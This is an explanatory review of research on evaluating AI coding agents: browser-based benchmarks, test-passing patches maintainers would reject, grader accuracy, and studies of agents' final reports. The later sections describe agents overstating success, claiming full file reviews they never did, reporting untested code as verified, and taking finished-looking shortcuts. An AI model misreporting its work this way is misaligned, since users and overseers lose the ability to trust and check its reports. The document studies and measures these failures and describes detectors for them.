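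The grader then tests each finished application on a set of workflows, which are tasks a user would want to do. On a social network, one workflow is to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. Each application has between 6 and 23 workflows, and the whole benchmark has 964, with about ten steps each. A browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the steps by clicking and typing, and records whether each one worked. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's accuracy is its average score over the 50 held-back applications. An application that doesn't start scores zero.

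The grader never looks at the code or at any tests the agent wrote, so the mocked unit tests that passed in the coupon example would not affect the grade. For the web shop, a workflow might put £50 of goods in the basket, enter SAVE10 and check that the total is £45. *SWE-Lancer*, a 2025 benchmark that Tran and colleagues compare with theirs, had already used end-to-end tests on a million dollars' worth of real freelance jobs, but those jobs were limited changes to existing software.

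In March the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows and the worst, Grok 4.1 Fast, passed 1.2%. Among failed workflows in applications that started, 46.7% failed because the agent had left out a feature in the specification. Another 20.4% failed because signing up, logging in or user roles didn't work, and 14.8% because the application blocked something it should have allowed. Using the application would expose most of these faults. But an agent could also notice a missing feature by rereading the specification alongside its code, so the scores reflect more than the harm from skipping browser checks.

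### Browser use and accuracy

Every model had a browser, but they used it to very different degrees. Tran and colleagues list the share of tool calls that went to each tool for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Terminal | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 61.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 48.5% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 56.9% | 17.6% |
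| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | 54.8% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2% | 41.8% | 1.1% |

Across all 16 models, the number of browser calls per application had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how long each model worked, so it isn't just a result of better models working longer. The number of code edits had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09). Tran and colleagues treat browser calls as a measure of self-testing, which they call a strong predictor of performance.

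Checking in the browser may have made the applications better, but these numbers can't establish that it did. With only 16 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. Some of the models are also closely related, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. A sample this small is also sensitive to a single unusual model. Removing Grok lowers the correlation between browser share and accuracy in the table from about 0.68 to 0.26.

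A more serious problem is that a capable model is likely to write better code and also to get the application running, work out how to operate the browser and remember to test. Controlling for time doesn't remove this problem, because time is a poor measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.6 took 21 minutes per application and reached 57.6%, while GLM-5 took 224 minutes and reached 23.4%.

Causation could also be reversed, since an agent can't click through an application that won't start. Of the five weakest models' applications, 14.0% never started and 73.2% scored zero. Three of the weaker models (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) also ran with image input turned off, so screenshots would have helped them little.

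The models had instructions to browse the running application and take screenshots before submitting, along with a statement in capital letters that testing was critical. The number of browser calls therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions. In the data-table experiment, by contrast, nobody told the agents without supplied tests to open a browser, and none of them did.

A lack of tools can't explain Grok's behaviour, because it had a browser and was explicitly told to use it, but hardly did. The other five models in the table made more than a tenth of their calls in the browser, which is roughly what one would expect if training had merely failed to reward browser checks. But no comparison group had the browser without the instruction, so the effect of the instruction is unknown.

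### The scores in December 2026

The March scores are far out of date. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) lists 53 models, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 3 December with 83.52%. That is about 22 percentage points above the best score in March, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November.

A workflow now passes only if every step succeeds. Under the old rule, a ten-step purchase in which only the discount failed would have passed. The difference can be large. If each of ten steps works with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance that all ten work is

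0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

and the chance that at least nine work is

0.97¹⁰ + 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.97

So the same application would pass about 97% of such workflows under the old rule and 74% under the new one.

Other changes raise scores. A second model now checks each failure against the screenshots and other records, and the failure counts only if they support it. Vals AI also fixed or removed steps that were impossible or ambiguous. It then applied the new grading to applications the models had already built, and all the scores fell. The improvement since March is therefore probably larger than 22 points. The leading model still fails about one workflow in six.

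### Similar test scores, different applications

MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench, where agents repair existing projects and the projects' tests grade the result. On Vibe Code Bench they were 42.7 points apart, with MiniMax M2.5 at 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6%.

The level of grading may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ. SWE-bench gives the agent a working project and a described fault, while Vibe Code Bench gives it an empty folder and requires it to set up a database, user accounts and several connected programs. MiniMax also had to do this without image input. A fair comparison would grade the same pieces of work both ways. The gap has narrowed, at least for MiniMax, whose newer M4 model scores 76.43% on the current version of Vibe Code Bench, about 7 points behind the leader.

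*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with different tasks, taken from real use of an application-building service. The tasks covered 15 applications, and grading was again based only on what a user would see. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%. None of the four open-weight models exceeded 12%, although such models can compete with the leading models on SWE-bench.

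ViBench also includes tasks in which agents add features to an existing application, which are closer to the coupon task. The agents found this easier than building an application from scratch when the existing one was a stable reference version. But when the models had to extend their own earlier work, seven of the nine did worse, and complete failures became much more common. The agents in *FeatureArc* had the same difficulty, and their logs show that they hardly ever noticed the errors they had left behind.

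### Controls that don't respond

A page can contain everything the user asked for and still not work. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the appearance and behaviour of each control separately. The researchers gave agents the design files for ten web applications and eight Android apps and asked them to build complete, running software, including the server and database. People had marked 8,487 buttons, fields and other controls in the designs and recorded what most of them should do.

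A script looks for each control in the finished application and scores its placement, *L*, between 0 and 1. It then operates the control and scores its behaviour, *B*, on the same scale. The joint score is the average of *L* × *B* over the controls, so a perfectly placed button that does nothing adds zero. On the web, 13 of the 14 combinations of model and harness scored lower on behaviour than on placement, with averages of 0.543 for behaviour and 0.642 for placement. The best joint score was 0.553, from Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness.

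In an audit of 12 of the 14 systems, 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control from which the script detected no response. This figure is weak evidence that controls often didn't work, because each web design has more than 300 marked controls on average. If the script scored 300 of them, and each failed independently, a failure rate of less than 1% would leave 90% of applications with at least one broken control. The script can also miss a real response. In a small comparison covering 24 controls, it agreed with people in 88% of cases. An error rate anywhere near 12% would flag almost every application, even one that worked perfectly. The average behaviour score of 0.543 is better evidence, because a few false alarms can't lower an average that far.

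The scripts check whether the application responds, such as by opening a dialog or changing the page. In most cases, this is a weaker test than checking whether the response is correct. For example, a coupon button that did nothing would fail, but one that displayed "Coupon applied" without changing the £50 total might well pass.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed instructions to look at the picture of each page before writing it and to compare the finished page with the design afterwards. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened the pictures, and in 73.0% it skipped the comparison. Codex can read images but never opened one in 71.1% of its runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. However, when the instructions named a framework, the two models tested used it in 88.3% of runs.

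A grader that looks only at the result would see whether an agent used the required framework, but would usually miss whether it compared its work with the design, because a comparison doesn't affect the code unless it leads to a change. Training that rewarded results and ignored how agents reached them could therefore explain the difference, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Choosing a framework is also much less work than comparing a dozen pages with their designs.

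For two of the models, the researchers compared runs that had only a written description with runs that also had the pictures and layout data. With the added material, the average number of tool calls rose from 53.5 to 71.5, but the joint score hardly changed. This is another reason for caution about the correlation between browser calls and accuracy, since more calls don't help unless the agent uses what it sees.

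### Working builds and incomplete applications

The *GLM-5* team's own evaluation puts two levels of checking side by side. It first builds each web project and confirms that it runs. An agent then opens the application and goes through a list of requirements. *GLM-5* gives a build success rate of 98.0%, so almost every project would pass a check at that level. The results in use were much lower:

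| | HTML | React | Vue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual requirements met | 76.3% | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 38.9% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did better but still completed only 39.7% to 52.2% of tasks. A successful build is therefore weak evidence that the application does everything the user asked for. The build check was still informative for GLM-4.7, the previous model, which could build only 65% of its React projects, but it provides almost no information once nearly every project builds.

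Part of the gap between the two rows is arithmetic. If a task had four requirements and each had an independent 77% chance of being met, all four would be met only 35% of the time. Counting only perfect results also treats every requirement as equally important, although a shop owner would reject a checkout for overcharging customers and not for an uneven margin.

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, dealt with this by deciding in advance which requirements an application can't do without. They interviewed more than 30 practitioners, mostly software developers, and wrote 100 problems with 2,596 separate criteria. The tasks that matter most to the user are core tasks, and each has some mandatory criteria. A core task passes only if it meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. For an application with *n* core tasks, success is then

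*S* = *B* · *P*₁ · *P*₂ · … · *P*ₙ

where *B* is 1 if the application builds and runs, and each *P* is 1 if that core task passes. Otherwise they are 0, so a single failed core task makes the whole application a failure.

Five recent models in OpenHands had an average task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded. One published example, a financial dashboard, scored 90.48% on its tasks. When the tester entered a negative transfer amount, the dashboard made it positive and went on to the confirmation. After a valid transfer, the budget view didn't change. As with the coupon, neither fault produced an error message, so only someone who knew the right number would notice.

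The success rate depends somewhat on the 80% threshold. On a separate set of 30 problems, it fell from 58.22% to 44.89% when the threshold rose from 75% to 90%. So it's better to read the 51.52% figure as "roughly half" than as a precise measurement.

Qiao and colleagues had each model attempt each problem three times, and in 48.6% of cases some attempts succeeded and others failed. This inconsistency may matter more to a user. Even if a model has built a working dashboard before, the user can't assume the new one works, so someone has to try it.

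The models tested on JoyFrontBench scored 95.31% on responding to clicks, typing and other direct actions, but only 70.46% on visual quality, their weakest area, so agents don't always get the look right and the behaviour wrong. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because graders compared many visual features with a reference version and gave only half the points to a result they judged equally good. The JoyFrontBench applications also needed no server or database, whereas the VISTA applications needed both, and a fault like the coupon's can occur only when there are two programs whose results can differ.

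### How often the graders are wrong

A program that judges an application by using it is still a partial oracle, and it makes mistakes. Tran and colleagues had people test 18 applications by hand, in 1,401 steps, and compared their verdicts with those of four models. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the official March scores, matched the human testers' verdicts on 86.4% of steps. The figure was 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only 36.1% for GPT-5.2. The testers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, so the first three models' verdicts matched theirs nearly as often as they matched each other's.

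GPT-5.2's figure is lower than a coin toss would be expected to give. The paper doesn't explain why, but a grader that marked nearly every step as failed could produce this figure if most of the steps worked. The way the model worked with the browser software may have caused some of the trouble. The same model tied for third of the 16 as a builder. A model can therefore be good at writing applications but poor at judging them through a browser, and an agent with this weakness would gain little from testing its own work.

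Other benchmarks have also compared their graders with people:

| Benchmark | Grader | What people also judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | An evaluator that operates the browser through code | 1,082 steps | 99% |
| *GLM-5* | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 requirements | 94% |
| Guo and colleagues | A script | 24 controls | 88% |
| Tran and colleagues | A browser agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,401 steps | 86.4% |
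| Qiao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 726 criteria | 83.47% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some judgements are much easier than others. It is easier to agree on whether a button exists than on whether a page looks good, and *GLM-5* reports that most of its disagreements were about appearance.

Small error rates on individual steps can add up over a whole application. With about ten steps in a workflow and 86% agreement, the grader and a person would disagree on more than one step per workflow on average. If every step has to pass, one false failure is enough to reject a workflow that works. Errors probably cluster, which makes the problem less severe than this average suggests, but the risk of false failures explains why Vals AI added a second judge when it adopted the stricter rule. JoyFrontBench has the same weakness. It has compared individual verdicts with people's,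 but not yet the final decision on whether an application succeeds.

The test used to decide whether an application works can matter more than the choice of model. Guo and colleagues first judged whether a link worked by checking whether the browser's address changed. In many modern applications the content changes while the address stays the same, and sometimes the address changes but the page shows only a fallback. This rule agreed with people in 50% of cases. Comparing the content before and after the click instead raised agreement to 88%. A coding agent that tests its own page can also make the mistake of relying on the address.

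Grading only through the interface also misses faults that a short visit doesn't reveal, such as a shop failing to save an order. FullStack-Bench's grader also checks the database, which can reveal such faults.

### Patches that pass their tests

Coding agents often change existing software, and benchmarks still usually grade these changes with the project's tests. Researchers have checked these grades by asking people whether they would accept the changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an early comparison in August 2025. Its *Research Update* describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood.

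Only four of those 15 changes passed the tests, and one of the four still had a fault in its main function. The other three did what the issue required, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. So the reviewers mainly objected to things a user would never notice. The model is also long out of date, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

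In METR's later, larger study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, by five models without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have refused to merge (accept into the project) roughly half of the changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests.

Human review was also noisy. When the maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

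Some of the rejections concerned style or the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, and only these bear directly on whether the software works for its users. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

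In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied whether changes by three agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified behaved correctly. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers modified when they fixed the original issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing changes failed.

They then searched for faults that none of the existing tests could reveal. For each change, a language model compared the agent's version with the developers' version and wrote new tests that should pass on one and fail on the other. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing changes. A difference may be acceptable, since an issue can often be fixed in more than one way, so the researchers examined 77 of these changes by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. They estimate that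 the two problems together made the agents' published success rates about six percentage points too high.

One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary point in the plane produced an error message about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent made the library skip that check whenever evaluation was off. The agent's change removed the false error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let users create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the library is supposed to refuse. A single call with an invalid point would have exposed this fault, without the need for a browser. The existing tests were at the right level but didn't include that call.

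Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject another valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues. Overall, SWE-bench pass rates overstate how often changes are right, but by much less than METR's 24 points if the standard is correct behaviour rather than a maintainer's approval.

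Faults that get past tests and reviewers can still appear later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by five coding agents after popular open-source projects had merged them, and compared them with 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a change needed a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Weaker work or weaker checking may not explain the whole difference, because agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change. The same agent that made the original change wrote 69.6% of the fixes, which suggests that agents could often repair these faults once somebody had found them.

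## Completion reports compared with what was delivered

People who give a coding agent a task usually read its closing message before trying the software, and sometimes read nothing else. If the coupon agent writes "The coupon field now works" after running only unit tests, the shop owner has less reason to try one. An agent that resumes the work next week may rely on the same message.

Researchers have compared completion reports with the outcome of the task and with the agent's record of what it did. These comparisons can disagree, because an agent can describe every action correctly but wrongly claim that the feature works, or misdescribe its work on a task that succeeded.

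### Claims of success on failed tasks

In the AppWorld benchmark, coding agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it can record in a database whether it judges the task a success or a failure. Separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as it should have. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used published records of these runs to count false successes, where the agent recorded a success but the tests failed.

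Two of the four agent designs recorded a success whenever they finished, whatever had happened, so Advani left them out. With the other two designs, agents recorded a verdict in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the verdict was success. Agents of these two designs stopped without recording a verdict in another 1,042 runs. If those count as failures, the share of failures recorded as successes falls to about 49%. A user would probably care more about how often a recorded success was wrong, which was 1,425 times out of 2,014 (71%) by the counts in the paper's appendix. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

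Advani found the same behaviour in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service instead of programming. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can contradict them immediately, but only the telecom tasks had this feature, and they may differ from the others in other ways.

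A company could have another model read each run and flag the false successes. Advani tried this with five judge models on tau2-bench and measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. The best judge scored 0.64, while guessing would score 0.5. When the judges had to separate false successes from failures that the agent had admitted, they scored between 0.18 and 0.30, much worse than guessing, because they gave more credit to agents that wrongly claimed success than to agents that admitted failure. Using such a grader in training would teach agents to seek apparent success.

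Confident closing messages explain only part of this. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges saw only the list of actions and did no better, with a best score of 0.54. Advani thinks the judges took a long list of actions as a sign that the job was done.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested much newer models with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it didn't do, regardless of the quality of the work or the agent's intent.

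In each of five tasks, the agents had to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a decision on whether to release a payments service with 221 files, and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. Each set contained one to four planted defects and fit in every proprietary model's context window. The agents were asked to explain how they had scoped their review. Eight proprietary models worked in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Each model was given each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

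The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent or a subagent to which it had delegated part of the work. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
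| Left files unopened and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unopened files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In its report on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. A user could easily mistake this for a full review, just as a shop owner could mistake a successful build for a working checkout.

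The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, so an honest report was not a sign of thorough work, though the user could learn from it that more work remained.

In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. They conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, because the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. However, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183. A user who only wants to avoid being misled would still be better off with delegation.

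These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They tested claims about reading files, not claims that a feature works. The evidence of misreporting is unusually clear because logs can show whether an agent opened a file.

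### Reports on software that agents built

For programming work, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, checked 61 final reports against the agents' logs, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. The task was to build or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. AppWorld shows the same asymmetry, since all 454 runs in which the agent recorded a failure had failed. Admissions of failure therefore seem much more reliable than claims of success.

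In four of the nine contradicted reports, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Only nine of the 40 reports counted as unsupported, but the test was narrow. A report failed only if the agent's own records contradicted it, regardless of how the work later did on the hidden tests. Of the 23 completion reports on agents built from scratch, 17 passed. Yet 47 of the 50 agents built this way scored below 30 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 14 of those 17 reports must have been about agents that mostly didn't work. The builders had only two example cases to test with, so a report could be accurate about those and still tell the user very little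 about how the agent would handle others.

### An assay in which false reports were rare

Parikh (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. Each agent received a one-line instruction and a small code repository that contained a right way to do the job, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. Parikh tested 14 configurations (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and eleven models in the open-source OpenCode harness) on six scenarios, three times each.

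In the four scenarios that involved ordinary work (12 runs per configuration), most configurations never took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared final messages with command logs, looking for agents that claimed passing tests they had never run, left out a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, but most configurations never did.

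Twelve runs are too few to rule out the shortcut in any single configuration. A configuration that took it 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 12 runs. But the behaviour was clearly uncommon across all 168 work runs, which needs explaining because more than half of all runs in OverclaimBench ended in a misleading report.

The most likely reason is the amount of work involved. In a small repository, doing the job properly takes little more effort than the shortcut, whereas opening 240 proofs is tedious and claiming to have opened them takes no effort. The assay also tested for a particular kind of misconduct. It would not count an agent as taking a shortcut if the agent made a real change, ran real unit tests and then reported that the feature works, even though the user may still receive something broken.

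The agents differed much more in the remaining scenarios, where the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did this. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode, so the harness can affect what an agent discloses as well as how it works.

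### Reports in real development sessions

*SWE-chat* (2026) is a growing collection of coding sessions in public repositories, recorded by developers who chose to install a tool that logs their conversations with agents. By September 2026 it contained more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 repositories. These users were working on real projects and could object when an agent's report turned out to be wrong.

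In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from an early version of this collection and another source. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and 22.58% of these involved the agent reporting its own work inaccurately. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of corrections and pushback fell, so the growing share doesn't establish that inaccurate reports became more frequent.

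In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-chat more closely, using two separate samples. To estimate how common the problem is, they drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After removing reports that were outside the study's scope and a few that were unclear, they had 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

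With 435 reports, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The sampling method adds more, because a report from a long session with many reports was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Yang and colleagues therefore present 37.24% as a description of these reports, not an estimate for the whole collection. The figure also includes unfaithful claims about work that was delivered, so it doesn't measure how often features were broken. For example, one agent did create four to-do files but reported that the total had gone from six to fourteen, when it was really ten.

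The second sample shows what kinds of false claims agents make. It started from the 1,221 inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and kept cases from SWE-chat in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. The researchers could classify 339 of these claims:

| Kind of claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | **235** | **69.3%** |
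| Part of the required work was missing or wrong | 110 | 32.4% |
| The promised behaviour failed under some condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| An intermediate result served as proof that a feature works | 56 | 16.5% |
| **Misreported observation**, such as a wrong count | **45** | **13.3%** |
| **Faulty technical explanation** | **42** | **12.4%** |
| **Misattributed evidence**, such as a result from another version | **28** | **8.3%** |

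Some claims belong to more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent acknowledged. Users readily notice when a feature reported as working doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong explanation of why it broke. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. For the same reason, multiplying 37.24% by 16.5% wouldn't give the share of reports that treat a weak check as proof.

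### Three claims that went beyond the check

In the first case, a plugin for OpenCode hung at startup. The agent rebuilt it and ran a separate startup test with a mock client, which passed in 19 milliseconds. It then reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried again straight away and the plugin still hung. The test had missed the problem because it didn't use OpenCode's real services.

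The test and its result were real. The mistake was assuming that what worked with the mock would also work in the real program, and the same assumption hides the wrong field name in the coupon example. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) found in a controlled study of 13 tasks that agents could report the facts of a check correctly without reaching the right verdict. In another of the paper's controlled studies, all 122 verdicts were correct, although 16 responses misreported facts. So a reader who confirms that the startup test passed has not yet confirmed the agent's conclusion.

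In the second case, a user wanted to see all the serious findings in a search tool, which returned at most 100 results. The agent raised the service's default limit to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again. But the page sent its own limit of 100 with each search, which overrode the new default, so the user saw the same results as before.

As with the coupon, a hand-typed request could have seemed to confirm the repair because it could leave out the limit that the page always sent. There was a similar mismatch in the data-table experiment, where an agent's closing message named a component library but the agent hadn't delivered the library's main functions.

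In the third case, the agent was already checking a live service, the level closest to the user. It pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its output named an older version of the code because the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started. A health check typically shows only that something is running and responding. The agent needed to compare the version number with its own fix, or try the behaviour the fix was meant to change.

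Only the plugin case belongs to the 16.5% of claims in which the agent treated an intermediate result as proof. Yang and colleagues classify the query-limit case as a condition the agent didn't handle, and the healthy-service case as evidence from the wrong version. Agents could therefore probably have caught more than 16.5% of the false claims by using the product, though the study didn't count how many.

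### What a false report costs the user

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the disputed report until the user and the agent had finished dealing with it. This took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, which includes the agent's responses and commands but not the time the user spent reading, testing and typing. Half the cases took 5.57 minutes or less, but a tenth took more than 32.

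Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The rate was still 30.71% when the first complaint in each case was excluded.

False reports account for only part of the lost time and annoyance. The time includes repairing the software, and the plugin would have needed repair even if the agent had reported its test accurately. Broken software also annoys people regardless of what the agent reports. On the other hand, the cases cover only false reports that somebody caught, and a user who believes one may be harmed by it much later. None of these studies compared equally broken work with and without an honest report, which would be a fairer measure.

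### Detecting unsupported claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the preceding records. Its instructions are based partly on the kinds of false claim in the table. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a simple prompt asking it to find unfaithful claims. The researchers tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

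| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. At that rate, 1,000 claims would include about 205 unfaithful ones. FaithDetector would catch about 178 of them, miss 27 and wrongly flag 18 faithful claims. The baseline would catch about 122, miss 83 and wrongly flag 33 faithful claims.

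In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy and the baseline didn't. In another report, the agent stated that an installation command had created a certain file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, and the researchers counted this as a false alarm.

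FaithDetector's results are far better than those of Advani's judges, but it runs on a much newer model and has a different task. It checks whether the records support each claim, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. Checking claims against records is often easier. If an agent tested a plugin only with a mock, the records are enough to show that the agent shouldn't have promised the plugin would start normally, even though they can't show whether it will. FaithDetector's measured accuracy also depends on the researchers' labels, which they warn may share some of its errors.

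### A feature that failed after 828 tests passed

In some projects, nobody tries the complete feature until long after the agents have finished. Raph's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* describes a case from SAM, an open-source platform that runs coding agents on a customer's own cloud servers. Raph directs the project, and AI agents write most of its code. The agents delivered a new feature in eight pull requests. A user would type in a task, and the platform would set up a server, start Claude Code and give it the task, all without supervision. The 828 tests for the web interface passed, as did tests for other parts.

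When Raph submitted a real task, the platform set up the server and workspace and marked the task as in progress. Then nothing happened, and the logs contained no errors. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first message because the platform had never sent it the task.

| Where someone could have found the gap | What was there | Why the gap remained |
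|---|---|---|
| Specification | The task text becomes the first message in the chat | It didn't explain how the text reaches Claude Code |
| Documentation | The server starts a session with the task text as its prompt | It described the plan, and nobody compared it with the code |
| Division of the work | Eight tasks with clear boundaries | Each assumed that another part delivered the prompt |
| Source code | A function named `createAgentSessionOnNode()` | Despite its name, the function led only to a stored record of a session |
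| Tests | 828 for the interface, and more for other parts | They tested each part separately |
| Automated code review | Real faults found in every pull request | It examined the code, not whether the feature did its job |

Even a check in the browser could have missed the fault. Claude Code started only when someone's browser connected to the workspace, so Raph's visit may well have started it. A tester who opened the workspace and typed a prompt would have seen a working agent. The right check was to submit a task, stay out of the workspace and wait for results, because that is how a customer would use the feature.

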